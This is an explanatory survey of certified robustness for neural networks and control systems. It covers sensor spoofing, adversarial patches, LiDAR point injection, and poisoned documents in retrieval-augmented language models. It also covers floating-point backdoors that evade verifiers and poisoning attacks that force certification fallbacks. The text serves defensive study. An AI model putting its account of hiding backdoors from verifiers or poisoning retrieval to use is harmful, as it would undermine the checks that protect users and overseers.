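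Certificates for small changes to every input value don't cover such attacks, because false data can change part of the input to any value and leave the rest unchanged. In the example network, an attacker who controls the sensor for x2 can report 1 instead of 0.5. The score then drops from 0.5 to −1.5, and no method could certify the decision, because it depends on x2. A guarantee is possible only if the untouched data are enough to determine the answer, whichever part of the input is false.

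### Outvoting a false sensor

The simplest way to meet that condition is to measure the same quantity several times and use the median, the middle reading after sorting. Suppose two working altimeters read 1,000 and 1,020 feet, and an attacker controls a third:

| Third altimeter | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 673 |
| 1,012 | 1,012 | 1,011 |
| 50,000 | 1,020 | 17,340 |

An attacker who controls one of three altimeters can move the average of their readings anywhere, but the median stays between the two honest readings. In general, the median of 2f + 1 readings tolerates f false ones. At least f + 1 readings are at or below the median, and at least f + 1 are at or above it. Only f readings are false, so each group contains an honest one, and the median lies within the honest range. If the honest altimeters are accurate to within 15 feet, so is the median.

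Two altimeters are not enough because, as with duplicate computers, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong.

Taking the median of several sensors can also make a small-change certificate useful again. Suppose three sensors measure each input of the example network, at most one in each group of three gives false readings, and the rest are accurate to within 0.05. The median for each input is then within 0.05 of the true value, which is inside the certified radius of 1/15.

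The weak point is the assumption that at most f sensors are wrong. Three satellite receivers on the same aircraft all pick up the same fake signal and report the same wrong position, so the median is wrong too. Sensors that work on different principles avoid this, but they may be less accurate. An inertial navigation system, which tracks the aircraft's own accelerations, doesn't use radio signals but drifts over time. If an uncompromised sensor can be a mile off, the median can be too.

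It is also hard to justify a value of f without knowing what attackers are doing. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the GAO, states that the FAA has identified spoofing and jamming as threats but has not completed its risk assessments and has no defined way to detect all such threats in real time.

### Estimating the state of a moving system

Most control systems combine different measurements over time. For example, a train's state consists of its position and speed. A position sensor alone can determine both, because two readings in a row also give the speed, but a speed sensor alone cannot determine the position, because it doesn't measure where the train started.

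Secure state estimation means recovering a system's state when an attacker controls some of the sensors. The standard theory assumes a linear system, in which the next state is a known matrix times the current state, plus the effect of known commands, and each sensor reading is a weighted sum of the state's values. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) calls such a system k-sparse observable if the remaining sensors still determine the state after any k sensors are removed. Without noise, the state can be recovered exactly despite k attacked sensors if and only if the system is 2k-sparse observable.

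The number doubles because the attacker can make two different states fit the readings equally well. Suppose that after some 2k sensors are removed, two states fit the remaining readings. The attacker can then make k of the removed sensors match the false state, while the other k match the true one. Either state now requires exactly k sensors to be false, so the readings cannot show which is right. Attacked sensors must therefore be a minority. As *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) points out, if half the sensors could be false, removing twice that number would leave none.

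The condition can fail even when only a minority of sensors give false data. For example, suppose a train has two position sensors and three speed sensors, and one of the five is false. Removing both position sensors leaves only speed measurements, so the condition fails. With three position sensors and no speed sensors, one of them false, the condition holds.

Suppose at most k of p sensors are attacked, and any p − 2k sensors are enough to determine the system's state. A computer can then find the state by trying every set of p − k sensors until all the readings in one set fit a single state. *Fast state estimation under sensor attacks* (2020) describes this exhaustive search. The state it finds is correct because at least p − 2k sensors in the set are unattacked, which is enough to determine the state. With 20 sensors and five attacked, there are 15,504 sets to try.

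*On Redundant Observability* (2018) shows that this is the same problem as correcting errors in a code, with false readings in place of flipped bits. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) proves that a similar condition, again with the numbers doubled, applies when an attacker also falsifies commands to motors or valves, although the estimate may then arrive late.

Real sensors are noisy, so the estimator must accept small mismatches, and an attacker can hide small errors among them. The theory also requires an accurate linear model, and no such model links the pixels of a camera image to the meaning of a road sign, so image classifiers need a different approach.

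### Masking every place where a sticker could be

An adversarial patch is a printed sticker whose pattern makes a network misread an image. It completely changes a small region of the image, and the attacker chooses the pattern and position. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) protects an existing classifier by covering parts of the image with blank squares, called masks.

The masks have to be large enough for every possible patch to fit entirely inside at least one of them. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. For a 5-pixel patch on a 32-pixel image, masks 9 pixels wide and 5 pixels apart are enough, which makes six in each direction and 36 in total. The system then classifies an image as follows:

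1. It applies each mask in turn and classifies the 36 masked images.
2. If all the results agree, it returns that class.
3. Otherwise, it notes the most common class. For each mask that gave a different class, it adds every mask in turn as a second mask and classifies the results.
4. If one of these first masks gives the same class with every second mask, the system returns that class.
5. If none does, it returns the most common class from step 1.

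To certify a test image, the developer checks that the network classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Counting each mask paired with itself, there are 666 pairs. If all 666 results are correct, no patch of the assumed size can make the system return a wrong class:

- Step 2 cannot return a wrong class, because one of the masks hides the patch and gives the correct class.
- Step 4 cannot either, because one of the second masks hides the patch and changes the result to the correct class.
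- If the most common class were wrong, the mask that hides the patch would have given a different, correct class. That class would have survived every second mask, so the system would have returned it in step 4 and never reached step 5.

On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the picture. Accuracy without an attack was 83.9%.

Traffic signs are harder because a mask can hide the one symbol that matters. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested the method on German signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With one ordinarily trained network, none of the 651 speed-limit images could be certified, because 30, 50 and 80 look the same once the digits are hidden. They then trained networks on images covered by pairs of the same masks, with extra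 masks over the centre. The results for a ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, were:

| | Ordinary training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the defence, no patch | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Accuracy with the defence, under attack | 74.6% | 85.7% |
| Certified accuracy | 4.8% | 60.0% |

The attack targeted the undefended network, so a patch designed to defeat the masks might do more damage than the second row shows. The certified figure holds for any patch, including one designed to defeat the masks. It comes from 2,000 test images and one training run.

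The assumed patch size seriously restricts the certificate. If a sign 70 centimetres across fills the picture, the certificate covers one square sticker about 11 centimetres wide. It does not cover a larger sticker, or two stickers far apart. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) calls the need to know the patch's shape and size in advance impractical. Designers can use larger masks or more of them, but the network then has to recognise signs from less of the picture.

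The method also takes a lot of computation. A camera producing ten images a second would need at least 360 classifications a second, and up to 6,660 if the masked images disagree. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masks and reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a 2% patch. Its theorems prove that at least k masks hide the patch, but not that the vote is then correct. The system returns a class that appears exactly k times if there is one, and otherwise the most common class. If one more masked image were classified correctly despite the patch, the right class would appear k + 1 times and a more common wrong class could win. The 75.5% is therefore not yet comparable with the figures for two rounds.

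### Images that already carry a patch

A certified accuracy of 60% is measured on a test set, so a car cannot use it to determine whether the guarantee covers the sign in front of it. Xiang and colleagues say they do not aim to guarantee individual images met in operation. Running the same check on the road would not help. If a patch has fooled the network, the check always fails because masking the patch gives a different class from the unmasked image.

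*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solves this by using up to four masks at once. The system certifies a received image only if no further patch could change the answer. Restoring the pixels under the attacker's patch counts as a further patch, so a certified answer must be the same as the answer for the clean image. This guarantee assumes that the image contains at most one attacker's patch, and the certified answer is still wrong if the network misclassifies the clean image.

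The stronger guarantee covers fewer images. On ImageNet, 57.8% of clean images could be certified against a patch covering about 0.5% of the picture, but only 38.7% would remain certified after any such attack. For a 2% patch, the figures were 39.5% and 15.6%.

Detecting a patch is easier than recovering the right answer. A detector can raise a warning whenever any single mask changes the prediction. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certifying detection for almost all correctly classified images. But an attacker can trigger these warnings at will, which is acceptable only if a driver or a backup system can take over.

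### Points added to a laser scan

LiDAR, a laser scanner, measures distances in many directions and produces a cloud of points. An attacker can add false points by firing a laser at the sensor, or suppress real ones.

*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) applies partition voting to the points in a scan instead of to training examples. Each point's coordinates determine its group, and a single network classifies each group. The certified radius follows from the vote lead as before, so a decision won by 260 votes to 120 stays the same if up to 70 points are added or deleted, or up to 35 are moved. *PointGuard* (2021) uses random subsets of points instead, which makes the guarantee probabilistic.

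On ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional shapes, PointCert achieved 79% certified accuracy against any change to 50 points, while PointGuard and a method based on random noise achieved 0%. But *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) cites one real attack device that injected 4,200 points and another that injected 16,000. To withstand 4,200 added points, the winning label would need to lead by at least 8,400 votes, and each group would need enough points to be recognisable.

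The certificate also applies to a scan of a single object, but a car first has to find the objects in a whole scene. Attackers can make it detect one that isn't there. The *ATLAS* benchmark simulates such attacks on recorded drives. When 500 to 1,000 injected points imitated a parked vehicle, nine modern detectors reported it in 32% to 54% of cases. Detectors that did better on ordinary data were generally fooled more often. One likely reason is that developers often paste copied objects into training scenes, which resembles the attack.

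Removing points was even more effective. When the simulated attacker erased a 20-degree sector of the scan, each detector missed the target vehicle in at least 94% of cases. Voting among the remaining points cannot reveal a vehicle if none of those points came from it.

### Combining different sensors

A camera could still capture that vehicle, but combining sensors in one network doesn't guarantee that the network will use the sensor with intact data. One of the nine detectors combined LiDAR with unaltered camera images but still missed nearly every vehicle in the erased sector. The benchmark counted a vehicle as found only if the predicted box closely matched the real one, so it would have excluded a rough detection from the camera.

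Certificates exist for such networks but cover only limited changes. *COMMIT* (2024) certifies combined camera and LiDAR systems against transformations such as rotation. *MMCert* (2024) takes a vote among predictions made from random samples, drawn separately from each kind of input. Suppose an attacker controls 20 of 1,000 image blocks and 10 of 1,000 groups of laser points, and each vote uses ten of each. At most 20% of the votes use a false block and at most 10% use a false group, so the attacker can affect at most 30% of the votes. The winner cannot change if its lead exceeds twice that share, or 60 percentage points. If the whole laser scan is false, there is no guarantee, because every vote uses false data.

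To protect against a completely false sensor, a designer can use the principle of the three altimeters. A camera, a LiDAR and a radar each get their own network, and the car brakes if at least two networks report an obstacle. If all three networks would be right on true data, one false sensor cannot change the decision. If each network were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right about 86% of the time, which would be the certified accuracy.

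Accidental failures use up the same redundancy that protects against attacks. In thick fog the camera may already be wrong, and an attacker then needs to feed false data to only one of the other two sensors. Fog can also affect the LiDAR, so the sensors' errors are not independent.

### Documents that a language model retrieves

Many language models look up documents before they answer, so anyone who can publish a web page may be able to give them false information. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) generates a separate answer from each group of retrieved passages and then combines the answers. For some questions, this certifies a minimum answer quality despite a limited number of malicious passages. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) also uses information about how reliable each document is, such as its search rank. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues,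 2026) compares small combinations of documents and chooses one that is close in meaning to most of the others, which avoids generating many answers. This requires more than half of the combinations to be free of malicious documents. With ten documents combined in pairs, two malicious ones leave 28 of the 45 pairs clean, but three leave only 21. The proof limits how far malicious documents can shift a numerical representation of the combined text, but does not guarantee that the model's answer stays correct. In one experiment with 20% of the retrieved documents poisoned, accuracy was 71% and the attack succeeded 1% of the time, but the proof does not guarantee either figure.

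## Does a proof about the model hold for the system that is deployed?

A certificate describes a network as a mathematical function, usually one that calculates with exact numbers. A deployed system rounds its results, may face several disturbances at once, and receives inputs that no developer has checked. EASA asks applicants to verify the implemented network as well as the trained one, because a proof about the trained network may not hold for the implemented one.

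### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Adding 1 to 2^24 gives a number that needs 25, so the computer rounds it back to 2^24. Subtracting 2^24 then leaves 0 instead of 1. The answer is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and also in 32-bit arithmetic if the computer subtracts before it adds 1. Processors split long sums into parts and add them in parallel, so the order of operations can depend on the chip, the software and the number of images processed together.

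The resulting errors are usually tiny. If the inputs of the example network move by up to 1/15, the score stays above 0.06, and 32-bit rounding shifts it by less than a millionth. But someone who controls the weights can make the errors much larger. Suppose an attacker adds 1,000,000 to h1 and subtracts 3,000,000 from the score. In exact arithmetic the two changes cancel, so the certificate stays the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers are 1/16 apart near one million and 1/4 apart near three million:

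- For x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, every value happens to fit, and the score is still 0.5.
- For x1 = 0.95 and x2 = 0.55, h1 should be 1,000,000.4 but becomes 1,000,000.375, and three times that becomes 3,000,001. The score should be 0.175 but comes out as 0 or −0.025, depending on the order of the remaining subtractions.

The network therefore no longer decides to act, although the inputs moved by only 0.05, which is within the certified radius.

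### Networks that detect their computer

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, added a neuron that computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 to a digit classifier. The neuron outputs 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and they connected it so that one of these values makes the network give wrong answers. The network was 98.11% accurate at one precision and 0.11% accurate at the other.

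Other versions behave differently depending on the order in which numbers are added. One of them was 0.11% accurate when a GPU processed images one at a time and 98.11% accurate when the GPU processed ten at a time with the same software.

Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 images. All of them missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the best-hidden version of the one that depends on order, although none of the eight computing environments tested had activated the latter. The verifiers caught the easiest version. Many verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but only to ensure that their bounds contain the exact result. The rounded result on another computer can fall outside those bounds.

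If a manufacturer fixes the precision, the rounding rule and the order of every operation, interval bounds calculated in the same order hold for the deployed network. Fixing all three is more realistic for a dedicated flight computer than for a general-purpose GPU. If the order is unknown, the verifier has to find the worst order, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard.

### A certificate that allows for rounding

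A Lipschitz-based certificate uses an upper limit on how fast the winning class's lead can shrink as the input changes. If the lead is larger than this limit times the radius of allowed input changes, the decision is safe within that radius. The limit has to hold for all inputs, so it is usually higher than any particular input requires, and this extra margin might have been enough to absorb rounding errors.

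Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that a proof about the model does not necessarily hold when the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic. Murray tested a certifier that calculates exactly and whose code Tobler and colleagues had proved correct. In ordinary 32-bit networks, false certificates appeared only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the usual radii, a search found none among the test images.

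Murray then added a million or more to each value in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the next, as in the example above. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, the search found an image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. It found 204 such false certificates on pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and 370 on CIFAR-10. The search was not exhaustive, so the true numbers may be higher.

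Murray's repair requires a larger lead. The lead must exceed the rate times the radius plus a limit on how much rounding could change it anywhere within that radius. Developers can tighten this limit by running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and measuring the rounding errors. The table gives certified accuracy for 32-bit networks:

| Data | Radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding covered | Rounding covered, with measurements |
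|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| Letters and digits, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because its input values are large compared with the radius, and rounding errors grow with the size of the values. The EMNIST network has the same architecture and loses less than one point. The new certifier rejects every false certificate found in the earlier tests, but it certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, so it cannot help with the many networks that run at that precision. Murray checked the theory by machine, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

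### Controllers proved safe in fixed-point arithmetic

Fixed-point arithmetic stores fractions as integers with a fixed scale, which makes rounding errors easier to bound. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) use it in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* to prove that a network controlling a machine keeps it safe for an unlimited time. They first prove that the machine stays safe even if every command is off by up to δ. A program then chooses enough bits for each number to keep the total rounding error below δ.

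The first step can expose a flaw in the control rules. Suppose a robot at distance p from a wall chooses a speed v for the next T seconds. If the robot can only move forwards, the rule p − T × v ≥ 0 is safe in exact arithmetic, but it lets the robot come right up to the wall, where even a slight error can cause a collision. Braking earlier only delays the problem, because small errors can keep pushing the robot forwards. The robot has to be able to reverse, and the rule becomes p − T × (v + δ) ≥ 0.

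Teuber and colleagues found a similar flaw in a published rule for adaptive cruise control. The rule was safe only if the car could brake at exactly its maximum rate. They corrected it and proved that a network with 256 neurons and about 12,000 parameters was safe under the corrected rule. Allowing for errors raised the proof time from about two minutes to nine, and generating the fixed-point code took another hour and a half.

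Two of the networks in an aircraft collision-avoidance system have been proved safe, although the full set of networks is known to be unsafe. Unlike a local certificate, these proofs cover every state the system can reach, if the equations describing the vehicle's motion are right. The proofs also require small networks.

The limit δ can cover inaccurate brakes or motors as well as rounding, but the combined error has to stay within it.

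### Two certified changes together

Separate certificates do not account for such combinations. In the example network, moving both inputs by up to 0.05 is safe, and so is changing both output weights by up to 0.2:

| Change | h1 | h2 | Output weights | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 1 | 3 and −1 | 0.5 |
| inputs, by 0.05 | 0.4 | 1.025 | 3 and −1 | 0.175 |
| output weights, by 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.8 and −1.2 | 0.2 |
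| both | 0.4 | 1.025 | 2.8 and −1.2 | −0.11 |

Each change lowers the score by more than half of its original value, so together they reverse the decision. If the inputs can be off by 0.05, the output weights can safely change by only about 0.12, compared with 1/3 when the inputs are exact.

Adding up the separate losses is not always sound either. Suppose a score is 2.1 − w × h, where w and h are both 1. Raising either one by 0.5 lowers the score from 1.1 to 0.6, so adding the two losses predicts a score of 0.1. Raising both gives 2.1 − 2.25 = −0.15. In *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) derive a limit for simultaneous changes that accounts for this effect with a term containing the product of the input and weight changes.

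They also tested digit classifiers against an attack that changed both inputs and weights. Adversarial training, which protects against changed inputs, left the networks at least as vulnerable to changed weights as ordinary training did. A training penalty based on the joint limit improved measured accuracy under the combined attack, but this result does not certify robustness.

Some methods certify against more than one kind of change at once. BFAVerifier covers bit flips in one parameter together with small input changes. Barrier certificates can cover altered training and test data, but the guarantee is only statistical. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) gives a deterministic guarantee for altered training data and inputs. It bounds the trained weights with intervals, much as Abstract Gradient Training does, then uses those intervals to run the network on a range of possible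 inputs.

On an artificial task with two inputs, this method certified 75% of test cases when every value could change by 0.001. On the task of telling handwritten ones from sevens, where guessing would be right about half the time, it certified 60% at a radius of 0.0001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that radius is about a fortieth of the smallest step between pixel values in an ordinary 8-bit image. Certified accuracy was higher when the network had first learned from 100 images assumed to be clean.

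FullCert also describes BagFlip, which covers a small number of completely changed values or labels in the training data and the input. BagFlip needs 1,000 models, and its guarantee is probabilistic. None of these methods covers bit flips, poisoned data and false inputs at once.

Certifying many inputs individually also cannot replace a search for backdoors, which must determine whether one trigger works across a set of inputs. Wurm proves that, for triggers built from a finite set of values, this problem is a level harder than certifying robustness. No manageable number of robustness checks can settle it in general, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

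### Test inputs and later inputs

Developers can use the share of test inputs they can certify to estimate what share of later decisions will be equally stable, provided that later inputs resemble the test set. This estimate does not guarantee that any particular decision will be stable.

The share of inputs certified as robust can vary greatly between networks with similar accuracy. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small digit classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used during training, and all were about 99.5% accurate. When each pixel could change by up to 0.007, the certified share of 100 test images averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. A manufacturer that retrains a network therefore has to repeat the certification, even if the data and settings are the same.

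Le and Cao also split the 100 images in half to see whether the networks that did best on one half did best on the other. Results on the two halves were closely correlated for digits, but the correlation was as low as 0.31 for images of frost on Mars. Each half had only 50 images, so chance may explain part of the difference.

A certificate computed at run time applies to the input the system has received. If the certificate covers the largest possible sensor error, the decision is the same as it would have been with the true values. If certification fails, the system uses a fallback, such as a simpler program or a human operator.

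Run-time certification can fail even when the decision is safe. Suppose the true inputs to the example network are 1 and 0.5, but sensor errors of 0.05 change them to 0.95 and 0.55. The score is 0.175, so the decision is still right. But the certified radius around the received values is only about 0.023, so the system cannot rule out that errors of 0.05 have changed the decision, and it switches to the fallback. To prevent this with interval or Lipschitz-based certificates, the decision on the true input must have a certified radius of at least twice the sensor error. Developers could measure how many test inputs meet that condition.

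### Attacks that force the fallback

An attacker can exploit this by making certification fail. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) added a small white square to some training images and gave these images random labels. The network cannot learn a consistent answer for images with the square, so no class gets a clear lead and certification fails.

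With 1% of such images added, the share of digits carrying the square that were certified robust fell from 88.3% to 3.5%. The paper's summary reports a drop of up to 95 points with 1% poisoned data, but in the detailed results the 95-point drop occurs when the attacker controls the training procedure. In that experiment the network still classified 98.6% of the marked images correctly, so even an accuracy test on marked images would not have revealed the attack.

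For traffic-sign images marked with a square, poisoning cut the certified share from 83.0% to 40.8%, even though the network had been trained specifically for certification. For images without the square, the share fell by only about one point. A car that relied on run-time certificates would hand control to the driver whenever it could not certify a marked sign.

The cost depends on the fallback. If a human check costs 1,000 times as much as running the network, sending 1% of inputs to a human makes the average cost 11 times that of the network alone, and sending 90% makes it 901 times. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the full load.

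Two of the three existing backdoor defences tested found nothing, because they search for a trigger that leads to one particular class. The third removes inactive neurons. Even after it had removed 75% of them in one layer, only 38.0% of the marked images could be certified, compared with 90.8% of ordinary ones.

Later work has made false certificates harder to obtain. Tobler and colleagues found that an earlier certifier accepted any output whose class scores were all equal, at any radius, and that an attacker could search for inputs that produce such an output. Their certifier excludes this error, and Murray's also accounts for rounding, but neither prevents an attacker from making certification fail.

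FullCert bounds the effect of poisoning on a certified prediction, but it assumes small changes to existing examples, whereas this attack inserts new ones. Abstract Gradient Training can cover replaced examples if developers clip the gradients. However, it could rule out a forced fallback only if its bounds were tight enough to certify the marked images under every permitted poisoning, and its results on retinal scans suggest that they are still too loose.
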